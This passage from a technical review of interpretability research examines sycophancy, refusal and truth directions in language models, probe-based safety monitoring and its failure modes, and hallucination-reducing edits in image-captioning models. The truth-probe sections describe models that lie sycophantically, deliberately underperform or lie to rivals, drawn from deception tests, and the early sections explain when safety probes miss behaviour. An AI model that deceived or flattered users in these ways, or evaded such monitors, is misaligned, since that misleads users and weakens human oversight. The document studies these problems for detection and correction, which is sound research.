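| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a direction's probe score predicts whether deleting it will matter. Three models is a small sample for that claim, and the intervals for the two Qwen models overlap heavily. The Llama result is more informative because its interval excludes a drop as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. Even in Qwen2.5-7B, about three quarters of the flips remained after the deletion, so the direction is necessary for only some of them.

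*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) likewise reports a sycophancy direction that steered the model strongly but captured only part of the internal state behind naturally occurring sycophancy.

### A necessity check for safety probes

Developers who use probes to monitor a model usually check only that a probe's direction detects the behaviour and can steer it. After testing refusal and sycophancy directions in four model families, an independent researcher proposed also checking routinely whether deleting the direction reduces the behaviour. Directions that passed the first two checks often failed this one. In Gemma-2, for example, deleting the difference-in-means direction for refusal raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points.

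The suggested cause is an unrelated feature, such as formality, that varies a lot within each group of examples and also differs between the groups. The difference in means then points largely along that feature, and deleting it leaves the behaviour in place. The check therefore compares two candidate directions using cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length one:

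1. Compute the difference in means. Compute it again after deleting the direction along which activations vary most within the groups.
2. If the two vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.80, keep the first. Otherwise, use the second.
3. Delete the chosen direction at every token and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the change in the behaviour's rate.
4. Accept the direction only if the whole interval lies on the expected side of zero. Otherwise, raise an alarm.

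In Gemma-2, the second vector lowered refusals by 17 points. Across 22 combinations of model, behaviour and other settings, the check recovered all 17 causal directions and raised an alarm on the other five. The researcher chose the 0.80 cutoff using these same cases, though any value between 0.55 and 0.92 would have given the same results. An alarm shows that the chosen direction failed, but not that every direction at that layer would fail.

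### Patches that use a dormant pathway

Activation patching copies part of an activation from one run of a model into another. To patch a direction v, researchers replace the activation's component along v with the component from a source run:

h′ = h + (h_source·v − h·v)v

If the output then matches the source run's, v appears to carry the relevant information. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can be an illusion. Its 2023 version gives a small example. A network turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x), then outputs twice the second number plus the third, so its output is x. The first number doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero.

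Patching the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output from 1 to 5. The output changes because the difference in the ignored first number has made the dormant second number nonzero, but the result is exactly what we would see if the patch had found where the network stores x.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences where the model must work out which of two people receives an object. They trained one direction in an MLP layer's hidden activations and another in the residual stream to carry the order of the names. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means the preference reversed on average.

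| What the patch replaces | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part is the part that the layer's output matrix maps to zero in the case of the MLP, and the part that doesn't affect the attention heads known to use the name order in the case of the residual stream. The effect of the residual-stream direction survives both checks, which is good evidence against the illusion. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching the residual stream because everything computed earlier at that token position passes through it, so no dormant route can bypass the patch.

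In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about how networks represent information. They note that the MLP patch changed only about 4% of predictions, which they count as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in the 2023 version of their paper that a component can matter without changing a prediction on its own, because several such components together would change it.

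Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the disconnected part can make a valid direction look illusory. In the small network, removing it from (0, 0, 1), which picks out the third number, lowers the patched output from 5 to 1.8. But they don't rescale the shortened vector to length one. Doing so brings the output back to 5, so this example doesn't count against the check. Their advice to test trained directions on examples not used in training still holds.

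In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) measured how often searches find such pathways by planting hidden ones in four language models. The planted pathways were inactive on every test prompt. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of the successful patches from an optimised search worked mainly through planted pathways that pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. Measuring how far the patched activation lay from natural ones didn't identify these patches. Holding later neurons within their normal range and checking whether the effect disappeared worked better.

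In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard patches relied on neurons outside their normal range. But the same measure detected at most 2.6% of patches that used planted pathways made of unusual combinations of normal values, so it would probably miss natural pathways of that kind.

Grant, Han and colleagues find in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) that common interventions often produce unnatural activations. They argue that how harmful this is depends on the claim the intervention is meant to support. A developer who only wants to stop a behaviour may accept an edit that works through unnatural activations, but that edit is poor evidence of where the behaviour originates.

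### Why low cosine similarity does not show separate mechanisms

Suppose the next layer uses only the sum of two coordinates. Adding either (2, −1) or (−1, 2) raises the sum by 1, even though the two vectors have a cosine similarity of −0.8. Deleting either direction generally leaves part of the sum, while deleting (1, 1) removes all of it. A vector that steers well can therefore be a poor choice for permanent deletion.

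The same happens in language models. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares optimised vectors with difference-in-means vectors. In three models, the cosine similarity between the two kinds was between −0.04 and 0.04, yet they had comparable effects on behaviour. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports statistically equivalent effects from two sentiment vectors with a similarity of −0.54.

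*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) compares the components through which three refusal vectors act. The vectors had similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their sets of components overlapped by about 90% and were largely interchangeable.

But perpendicular vectors don't always work equally well. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained two vectors to improve mathematical reasoning while keeping them perpendicular to an earlier one, and neither performed as well as the earlier vector. Interventions are a better guide than angles, so work on refusal tests whether deleting one direction changes the effect of another. Work on truth uses an alternative measure, Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which accounts for how activations are spread.

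### Controls

An edit that lowers a failure rate from 40% to 20% across two equally common topics may have halved it in both, or eliminated it in one and done nothing in the other. Only the first result suggests a shared subspace. To tell such cases apart, and to rule out general damage, a convincing study needs several controls:

- Random subspaces of the same rank. If deleting one of these works as well, the original subspace isn't special. A direction that failed the probe test is another useful comparison.
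- Edits of matched size. In a stream of 4,096 numbers, a random direction typically contains about 1/64 of an activation's length, so deleting it changes very little. Some comparison edits should move activations as far as the real one does.
- Held-out contexts. New questions about birthdays test whether a direction works for birthdays. To test whether it is shared, researchers have to leave whole topics out when they estimate it.
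- Harmless inputs. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) finds that sycophantic and factual agreement are linearly separable, but that steering along a direction computed from both did not appear to target one more than the other. A test using only mistaken users would miss any loss of agreement with correct ones.
- Results for each context as well as the average, with intervals that treat replies to the same question as related. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) goes down to single inputs, measuring the cosine similarity between each example's own activation difference and the shared steering vector.
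- The same software and numerical precision with and without the edit. Aamir and Bin Adil found that lower precision alone changed about one label in ten, enough to hide or imitate an effect of five percentage points.

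## Truth and falsehood in text models

Many researchers have found a direction that separates true text from false in one setting. They disagree about whether the same direction works in other settings, and about whether editing a model along it makes the model more accurate.

### Evidence for a single direction

In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) studied contextual hallucinations, statements that a given source doesn't support. They fed the source, followed by a candidate sentence, to a separate language model called the observer. A linear probe then used the observer's activation at the final full stop to classify the sentence as faithful or hallucinated. The observer doesn't have to be the model that wrote the sentence, so the method also works on text from models whose activations are private.

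The researchers trained the probe on news summaries in which GPT-4.1 had rewritten one sentence, either faithfully or with an invented detail. They also built ContraTales, a set of stories whose last sentence contradicts an earlier one, as when a bald man goes for a haircut. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of flagged sentences that are hallucinated with the share of hallucinated sentences that the probe flags. The probe scored 0.99 on CNN and Daily Mail summaries and 0.97 on BBC summaries, but only 0.75 on ContraTales, where a larger observer reached 0.84. If half the sentences are hallucinated, flagging every sentence scores 0.67.

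A probe trained on one news collection worked almost as well on the other. This is a narrow test of transfer because the same kind of prompt produced the hallucinations in both, and O'Neill and colleagues warn that such text may have patterns that natural errors lack. The same three MLP layers contributed to a probe's score in the same pattern on all three datasets, not just the news collections.

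O'Neill and colleagues then steered Gemma-2-2B by adding the probe's direction once at the start of each summary. A GPT-4.1 judge found hallucinations in 86% of 128 summaries at a strength of +60 and in 35% at −60. But the repetition rate was 84% at −60, compared with under 5% at +60. Repetitive text makes fewer claims that could be false, so part of the drop in hallucinations may come from repetition rather than better accuracy. When they ran a similar probe on a million passages of ordinary text, the passages with the lowest hallucination scores were also repetitive, so the direction may partly measure repetition.

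The true and false statements that Marks and Tegmark collected provide better evidence of a shared component. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their probes with a classifier that uses only the wording. Both were trained on plain and negated statements about which country a city is in, then tested on negated statements about Spanish translations. The wording classifier was right half the time, no better than guessing, while the probes reached 96% and 99% accuracy in two Llama-2 models.

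Transfer also seems to improve as models become more capable. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on every topic in Llama-2-7B, worked on four in Llama-3.1-8B, and worked on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, although any AUROC above 0.5 counted as working. In the 8B model, probes trained on simple statements also transferred to exam questions, where they generally did better than probes trained on those questions. Keeping only the trivia answers that one such probe rated as true raised accuracy from 55% to 64% and discarded a fifth of the answers. Bao and colleagues did not test whether the model uses the direction.

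Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, deleted the difference in means between factual and hallucinated text, and detection fell from an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.50, averaged over three models and three datasets. The LEACE theorem predicts this drop for any label with two values, so the result doesn't show that hallucination occupies one direction. In fact, the differences in means from the three datasets were perpendicular to one another.

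### Different tasks, different directions

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on each of seven question sets to predict whether a model's own answer was right. Two sets covered general knowledge, two reading comprehension, one biology, one simple arithmetic and one longer mathematical problems. In Qwen2.5-7B, probes transferred well among three sets that mostly require factual recall (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), but not between those sets and the biology or mathematics sets. Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results.

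Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, while the pair from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which transferred well, was above 0.7. Azizian and colleagues call the low-similarity pairs near-orthogonal, but they use the term loosely. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Similarity predicted transfer only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.59.

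The stronger evidence is that training on a mix of sets didn't help. A probe trained on six of the sets did substantially worse on the seventh than one trained on the seventh itself. A probe restricted to combinations of the six other probes' directions also did substantially worse, which means the seventh set's direction lay partly outside their span. A nonlinear detector that chose among 16 small networks for each input did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six sets.

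A single linear probe trained on all seven sets, however, performed about as well as the seven specialised probes combined. One fixed direction can therefore detect errors on all these tasks, but only if researchers already have examples from each.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with other question sets in *The Confidence Manifold*. Probes trained on one set scored 0.39 to 0.66 on others, and joint training raised this to 0.73 to 0.91 in instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. Detectors built from individual neurons also transfer poorly. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across six domains.

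A change in the type of question can also prevent transfer. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) trained a hallucination detector for BioMistral-7B on artificially generated questions about medical research. It scored 0.954 on questions of that kind and 0.474 on medical exam questions. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), probes for factual correctness transferred between two exam-style tests, but their directions were perpendicular or even opposed to the direction for choosing a plausible end to a sentence.

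Some of these failures may come from the training data rather than the model. If a model's wrong answers to trivia questions tend to be longer, a probe can learn to detect length, which may not indicate falsehood in other datasets. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, removed such cues by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to tell whether the word was appropriate. Correct and incorrect answers each appeared equally often with both words, so the answer alone could not predict the label. These probes, trained only on TriviaQA, beat ordinary ones in five of six transfer tests on three small models. On the question set HaluEval, for example, they scored 0.68 to 0.74, against 0.61 to 0.69 for ordinary probes.

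Bhandari and colleagues also found that small neural networks usually beat linear probes at this task, and they suggest that truth has structure that a single direction doesn't capture. But their label is in effect a product of two features, the answer's correctness and the added word. As they acknowledge, the networks may do better because they can compute this product themselves, as in the four-point example above. Their advantage therefore doesn't prove that correctness is encoded nonlinearly.

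They then tested how many directions the probe needed in Gemma-2-2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. With only the 16 directions along which the training activations varied most, the probe kept about three quarters of its above-chance performance on TriviaQA and HaluEval. On PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things, its performance with 16 directions was not significantly above chance, and it needed 256 to match its full performance. A subspace that seems large enough on familiar questions can therefore omit directions the probe needs for rarer ones.

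### Layer, task and instructions

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, put true and false statements in the prompt and tried to predict which were true by probing the model's activations. Azizian and colleagues instead probed for the truth of the model's own output. The table gives some of Poulis et al.'s results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
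|---|---|---|
| "The city of Paris is in France." | "The city of Paris is not in Australia." (layers 4–10) | about 0 |
| Counting over two cities | Counting over five cities | 0.57 |
| Counting over five cities | Counting over five cities | 0.82 |
| Sums with one operation | Simple facts about cities (layer 25) | 0.96 |
| Sums with two operations | Sums with three operations | below 0.65 |

An AUROC near 0 means the probe ranked nearly every true negated statement below the false ones. In early layers, the main truth-related direction flips when a statement contains "not", and a direction that ignores negation becomes dominant only in the middle layers. At layer 12 the two were about equally strong. Bao and colleagues probed the 8-billion-parameter model from the same family at layer 12, so the incomplete transfer to negations may partly reflect the choice of layer rather than the model's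 capability.

A probe trained on one-step sums worked well on facts about cities, so mathematics isn't necessarily separate from factual truth. The failures began when the model had to keep track of intermediate results, as in counting or longer sums. Poulis and colleagues note that the harder statements were also longer, so difficulty may not fully explain the failures.

Adding an instruction also changed the directions. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the probes for simple facts were almost perpendicular to those from the bare statements. Probes from differently worded questions were closely aligned with each other, and transfer from one-step sums to facts rose from 0.96 to 1.00. A direction estimated from bare statements may therefore fit poorly when the model is answering a question about the same facts.

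### The truthfulness spectrum

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that a model has some directions that track truth in every domain, some that track it in several, and some that track it in only one. A probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of these, so it can fail in other domains even though a general direction exists.

They tested this mainly in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with four kinds of data:

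- Statements of five truth types: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Peter Pan can fly") and ethical. There were about 1,200 examples of each of the first four types and 4,000 of the last.
- Sycophantic lying. The model answered a science or mathematics question, then answered it again after reading a biography of an expert who preferred a different option. If it switched to the expert's option, the reply counted as a lie. In the matching honest example, the expert preferred the model's original answer.
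- Expectation-inverted lying. The prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement violated the instruction and counted as the lie.
- Existing deception tests, involving insider trading, deliberate underperformance and role-play.

Every probe scored above 0.95 on its own domain. Probes trained on any one of the five truth types transferred well to the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. A single linear probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them.

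The expectation-inverted result needs careful interpretation because its labels reverse literal truth. A probe that perfectly tracked literal truth would score 0 on it, while one that perfectly tracked what the prompt called for would score 1. The two always agree in ordinary training data, so a probe trained on it can't learn to distinguish them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates the problem with a game in which a model should tell a secret bit to an ally and its opposite to a rival. In a Gemma-2-9B model that always lied to rivals, a probe trained only on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in rival conversations, compared with 1.000 for a probe trained on both kinds of conversation.

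The second probe had about twice as much training data, and it may have detected a copy of the bit, since the prompt stated it. Even so, a model may still represent the truth when a probe scores far below chance. This may be the case for Ying and colleagues' probe for expectation-inverted lying, which scored only 0.28 on the five truth types.

Sycophantic lying may be separate partly because of post-training, the stage that turns a model into an assistant. Probes trained on four of the truth types detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of the 70- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Qwen models showed the same shift only when the researchers constrained the probes' weights more tightly. Ying and colleagues suggest that the shift might make chat models more sycophantic, which this comparison doesn't establish.

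Azizian et al. and Ying et al. both found that one probe can cover every domain in its training data, but they disagree about what this means. Such a probe is good evidence that one direction can detect many failures, but poor evidence that deleting that direction would repair them. Suppose biology errors shift activations by (1, 0) and arithmetic errors by (0, 1). The direction (1, 1)/√2 detects both, although the two errors have nothing in common. Deleting it leaves half of each error's signal along its own axis. With seven perpendicular kinds of error, deleting the direction of their sum would leave six sevenths of each error's signal.

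### Predicting transfer from geometry

Ordinary cosine similarity was a poor guide to which probes would transfer. Ying and colleagues' activations had 8,192 entries but varied mainly along fewer than 200 directions, so two probes could differ greatly in entries that hardly affected their scores. They therefore compared the probes' weight vectors w_A and w_B by Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which uses the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations:

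cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √[(w_AᵀΣw_A)(w_BᵀΣw_B)]

For example, the probes w_A = (1, 3) and w_B = (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.8. If the two activation entries are uncorrelated, with variances of 100 and 1, the probes' Mahalanobis cosine similarity is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) ≈ 0.83, because they differ only in the sign of their weight on the second entry, which varies much less than the first.

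Across pairs of datasets, a linear fit to this measure predicted transfer AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity. The result is less surprising given that the formula's numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores, which makes the measure the correlation between those scores on the test data. Since w_B is nearly perfect on its own domain, any probe whose scores closely follow those of w_B will do well there.

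The measure uses the test data's covariance, so unlike ordinary cosine similarity, it can also differ between the two directions of transfer. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports such an asymmetry. Its probe for how a model verifies its own answers scored 0.934 when transferred from a logical-inference task to trivia, but 0.587 in the opposite direction.

Developers can't use the measure to predict transfer to a failure they have never sampled, because they need examples of that failure to train w_B. A high value also doesn't mean that deleting one probe's direction removes what the other detects. In the example above, the activation (10, 0) scores 10 on both probes. Deleting the direction of w_A changes it to (9, −3), which scores 0 on w_A but 18 on w_B.

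### Isolating general and specific directions

To find directions at both ends of the spectrum, Ying and colleagues extended INLP (iterative nullspace projection). Their version, Stratified INLP, has two stages:

1. Train a probe on all domains together, delete its direction, and repeat. Then do the same for groups of domains that still share a signal.
2. Train a probe on each domain alone, using what remains, and again delete and repeat.

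The stratified INLP that Ravfogel and colleagues proposed in 2020 is a different method.

The first stage produced five perpendicular directions that worked across all domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading. Directions from the second stage remained accurate on their own domain but were mostly near chance on the others.

Finding five general directions in a row is hard to explain if each domain has only one direction of its own. In the two-error example, deleting (1, 1)/√2 leaves biology and arithmetic errors shifted in opposite directions, so no second probe could detect both. But a trained probe's direction rarely matches (1, 1)/√2 exactly, and each domain may have several directions. The five directions therefore suggest that the domains share some structure, but don't show how much.

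Selective erasure gave further evidence against a single truth direction. Ying and colleagues used LEACE to erase the linear signal for one truth type and then retrained all the probes. Detection of the erased type fell to chance, but probes for the other types still worked on their own domains. If every type had relied on the same direction, all the probes would have failed. Some of the retrained probes now transferred to certain domains and failed on others, which suggests that some directions are shared by only some domains. They then fitted a model of overlapping subspaces to these results, and it assigned the most capacity to subspaces shared by three to six domains.

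### Detecting a falsehood and correcting it

Ying and colleagues tested separately whether their directions affect a model's answers, using Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA Verified. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

before and after adding a fixed multiple of a direction at layer 15. They tried 14 domain-specific directions and one general direction, all from Stratified INLP.

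| Direction added | Average change | Change where the model was most confident of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-specific | +0.05 | about +0.10 |
| General | −0.07 | about −0.11 |

The domain-specific directions helped mainly by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

These effects are small. A change of +0.05 raises the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%, and −0.07 lowers them by about 7%. Ying and colleagues say that the interventions changed the model's confidence rather than reliably reversing its answers. The comparison also favours domain-specific directions, because the test contains only factual questions and most of those directions came from factual data. The general direction mixes in variation related to sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even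 more harm. The directions might have ranked differently in a test on sycophantic replies. The interventions only added directions, so the results do not show what deleting them would do.

Ying and colleagues conclude that general directions may be enough for monitoring, but that reliable correction appears to need domain-specific ones. One explanation they offer is that the general direction is a sum of specific ones and that only the specific ones affect the output. In the two-error example, steering along (1, 1)/√2 to correct a biology answer would move the activation as far along the arithmetic axis as along the biology axis.

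Cho and colleagues achieved a larger steering effect, shifting Qwen2-7B's hallucination rate by 9.1 percentage points with a correctness direction. They also describe the subspace as necessary because erasing it reduced detection to chance, but that shows only that the probe relied on it. A probe applied at the final full stop, like that of O'Neill and colleagues, can flag a false sentence only after the model has written it. By then, the opening words of the reply may have committed the model to the rest (trajectory commitment).

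### Mistakes and lies

When a model writes a falsehood, its activations may represent it as true or as false. Bao and colleagues reserve the word "lie" for the second case, where the speaker knows the correct answer. If a model answers a plain question correctly and then switches to an expert user's wrong answer, there is good reason to think it still has the correct one. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, it probably had no correct date to report.

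The studies in this section differ in what they measure. Azizian and colleagues compared a model's answers with reference answers, so the errors they counted include honest mistakes. Ying and colleagues compared sycophantic replies with the model's own earlier answers, correct or not, although keeping only the correct ones made little difference. A probe for mistakes may detect uncertainty rather than truth. Cho and colleagues found that, on common misconceptions, probes far outperformed measures of the model's expressed uncertainty, but only matched them on standard questions.

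Lies and mistakes also need different repairs. An edit might stop a lie by restoring the influence of an answer the model already has. When the model is mistaken, moving the activation towards "true" could make the model more confident without supplying the missing fact, so an edit that made it say "I don't know" would be more useful. In Ying and colleagues' test, steering had almost no effect on questions where the model initially favoured the wrong answer.

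## Object hallucination in image-describing models: one subspace against several

The most direct comparison between a fixed projection and one composed for each input comes from tests of both on the same three image-describing models with the same benchmark. In these models, a vision encoder converts the picture into vectors that a language model processes alongside the text, so the edits still act on the language model's activations.

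### Nullu: one projection for every image

The fixed edit is Nullu, described earlier, which finds the leading directions of the activation differences between true and false captions. Yang and colleagues used photographs from MSCOCO, a collection with labelled objects, and had GPT-3.5 alter each accurate caption to mention plausible but absent objects. They averaged the activations over all tokens before taking the differences, and estimated a separate subspace for each layer in the upper half of the language model. They then replaced each of these layers' MLP weights W with (I − VₖVₖᵀ)W, where the columns of Vₖ are the layer's top k directions. They used k = 4 for LLaVA-1.5, 8 for MiniGPT-4 and 32 for mPLUG-Owl2.

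To interpret the directions, Yang and colleagues looked for the output words most closely aligned with them. In LLaVA-1.5 these included "nearby", "background", "left" and "another", which captions often use to introduce one more object. The model also tends to produce such words when the picture is distorted, so the researchers suggest that the subspace reflects the language model's expectations about what a scene usually contains. In one example, the unedited model described a painting of a dog in Renaissance dress and added a dining table, a bowl and a clock. The edited model described the dress and the landscape behind the dog, but not the furniture.

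### A projection composed for each image

In *Beyond Global Editing* (2026), Cheraghian, Dastmalchi and colleagues argue that a single subspace captures the most common failure and misses rarer ones, as in the three-mode example above. They expect errors about objects, attributes and relations to have partly different directions. *GLSim* (2025) gives calling a blue car red as an example of an attribute error, and placing a cat on a table when it is underneath as an example of a relation error.

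They asked a language model for false captions covering all three types and computed a difference vector for each pair, averaged across layers. K-means, an algorithm that groups nearby vectors, sorted the differences into clusters. A singular value decomposition of each cluster k then gave a matrix Vₖ whose r columns span that cluster's subspace. (In Nullu, k is the number of directions, but here it labels a cluster.)

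For each new image, the method works as follows:

1. Mask 70% of the image's salient regions, and run the model on the original and masked versions.
2. Subtract the original activations from the masked ones to get a vector δ at each layer.
3. Score each cluster by ‖δᵀVₖ‖, the length of the part of δ that lies in its subspace.
4. Convert the scores into positive weights βₖ that sum to 1.
5. Replace each activation h with (I − Σ βₖVₖVₖᵀ)h.

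The assumption is that hiding visual evidence moves the activations towards the errors the model tends to make on that image. Masking worked better than blurring the image or adding noise, but this comparison doesn't test the assumption directly.

The last step usually shrinks components rather than deleting them. Suppose (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) span one cluster's subspace, and (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) span another's, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The edit changes (5, 5, 5) to (0, 1.5, 3.5), deleting only the component that both subspaces contain. Cheraghian and colleagues say that the operation becomes a true projection if the subspaces are perpendicular, but that is true only if one cluster has all the weight. With seven perpendicular subspaces and equal weights, each component would keep six sevenths of its size.

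The edit is therefore strongest on whatever the clusters share. If every cluster had the same subspace, the weights would make no difference and the method would reduce to a global projection. The method's success is therefore not by itself evidence that hallucinations have separate modes.

The total deletion is also the same as in a rank-r projection, because the eigenvalues of Σ βₖVₖVₖᵀ sum to r. For LLaVA-1.5, Cheraghian and colleagues used seven clusters with four directions each, which spreads the total deletion of a rank-4 projection over up to 28 directions.

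### Results on captions

CHAIR, the main benchmark, has a model describe an image in detail and checks the objects it mentions against the image's labels. It measures the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object and the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated. The table gives the first of these, in percent, on 500 images. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, while beam search keeps several candidate texts.

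| Edit | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, greedy decoding | 20.40 ± 2.80 | 32.40 ± 2.20 | 22.90 ± 0.90 |
| None, beam search | 19.50 ± 2.30 | 30.10 ± 0.30 | 20.30 ± 0.70 |
| Nullu (Yang and colleagues) | 15.20 ± 0.60 | 21.40 ± 1.00 | 15.60 ± 1.20 |
| Adaptive (Cheraghian and colleagues) | 14.60 ± 0.35 | 21.01 ± 0.95 | 15.21 ± 1.01 |

Nullu achieves 90% to 97% of the adaptive method's improvement over greedy decoding. Yang and colleagues ran Nullu with beam search on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, so beam search is the fairer baseline for those two models. Against that baseline, Nullu still achieves 88% of the improvement on LLaVA-1.5 and 96% on MiniGPT-4. The adaptive method improves on Nullu by two or three captions in 500, and the two methods' reported spreads overlap in all three models.

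The evidence for the adaptive method is stronger when measured by the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated. In LLaVA-1.5, this share was 5.30% ± 0.03 with Nullu and 4.92% ± 0.05 with the adaptive method. In mPLUG-Owl2, it was 5.77% ± 0.01 with Nullu and 5.46% ± 0.01 with the adaptive method. The difference in MiniGPT-4 was again within the spread.

These spreads understate the uncertainty. The adaptive method's spread comes from ten runs intended to capture variation in the clustering, not in the choice of images. At a rate near 15%, a sample of 500 images has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. This sampling error matters if the two papers used different images. They may have, because the figures for Nullu and the unedited models are identical in both and probably come from the earlier paper.

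Neither edit removes most hallucinations. Under the adaptive method, the share of captions with a hallucinated object is still 65% to 72% of the share under greedy decoding.

### Results on questions about objects

POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in an image. Half of the objects are present. The absent ones are chosen at random, from common objects, or from objects that often appear alongside those in the image. OPOPE, an offline version, replaces the questions with a search for the same objects in the model's captions. Its F-score gives much more weight to precision, the share of objects found in the captions that are really in the image, than to recall.

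| OPOPE measure and edit | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, none (greedy) | 79.14 ± 0.89 | 71.22 ± 1.27 | 76.46 ± 0.92 |
| Accuracy, Nullu | 79.52 ± 0.04 | 71.92 ± 0.39 | 77.09 ± 1.37 |
| Accuracy, adaptive | 79.80 ± 0.02 | 72.20 ± 0.33 | 78.12 ± 1.02 |
| F-score, none (greedy) | 90.45 ± 0.86 | 90.04 ± 1.23 | 87.29 ± 1.15 |
| F-score, Nullu | 91.79 ± 0.04 | 92.07 ± 0.65 | 90.80 ± 0.52 |
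| F-score, adaptive | 91.92 ± 0.06 | 92.32 ± 0.32 | 91.68 ± 0.62 |

The adaptive method scores highest throughout, but its lead over Nullu is larger than the spreads only on LLaVA-1.5, where it leads by 0.28 points of accuracy and 0.13 points of F-score. Cheraghian and colleagues write that the method does not beat Nullu's F-score on LLaVA-1.5 or MiniGPT-4, which contradicts their table.

On the original POPE questions, part of Nullu's benefit comes from making the model say "yes" less often. When the absent objects were chosen at random, MiniGPT-4's accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, but the share of real objects it acknowledged fell from 97% to 79%. In captions, by contrast, the share of real objects mentioned changed by at most 1.3 points in any of the three models, so Nullu isn't reducing hallucinations simply by making the captions less complete.

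### Fewer hallucinations or worse captions

A caption that names no objects can't contain a hallucinated one, so a low CHAIR rate is only useful if the caption remains informative. Researchers therefore also report BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches human captions. Cheraghian and colleagues varied the number of directions per cluster in LLaVA-1.5:

| Directions per cluster | Captions with a hallucinated object | BLEU |
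|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.2% | 15.6 |
| 2 | 15.2% | 15.5 |
| 4 | 14.6% | 15.6 |
| 8 | 14.5% | 14.2 |
| 16 | 13.2% | 13.4 |
| 32 | 12.5% | 12.9 |
| 64 | 11.3% | 12.7 |

Using up to four directions reduces hallucinations with almost no loss in BLEU. Going from four to eight lowers the hallucination rate by only another 0.1 points but lowers BLEU by 1.4. The researchers chose four, and suggest that larger subspaces also contain information the model needs to describe the picture.

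Yang and colleagues found no such steady trend for their single subspace. The rate in LLaVA-1.5 was 20.2% with two directions, 15.2% with four, 17.8% with eight and 17.2% with sixteen. They reported the best of these as their main result, which probably slightly overstates how well the single subspace works. The adaptive method reached 16.2% with only one direction per cluster, some evidence for using several subspaces when each is small. But seven clusters with one direction each can cover seven directions, so a fair comparison would use a global subspace of about that size.

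### Is the benefit from adapting to the input?

The missing control is a version of the adaptive method with the same weights βₖ for every image. That would be a global linear edit, and its results would show how much the adaptation contributes. Comparing the adaptive method with Nullu doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation, because the two also differ in their false captions and in whether they estimate a separate subspace for each layer.

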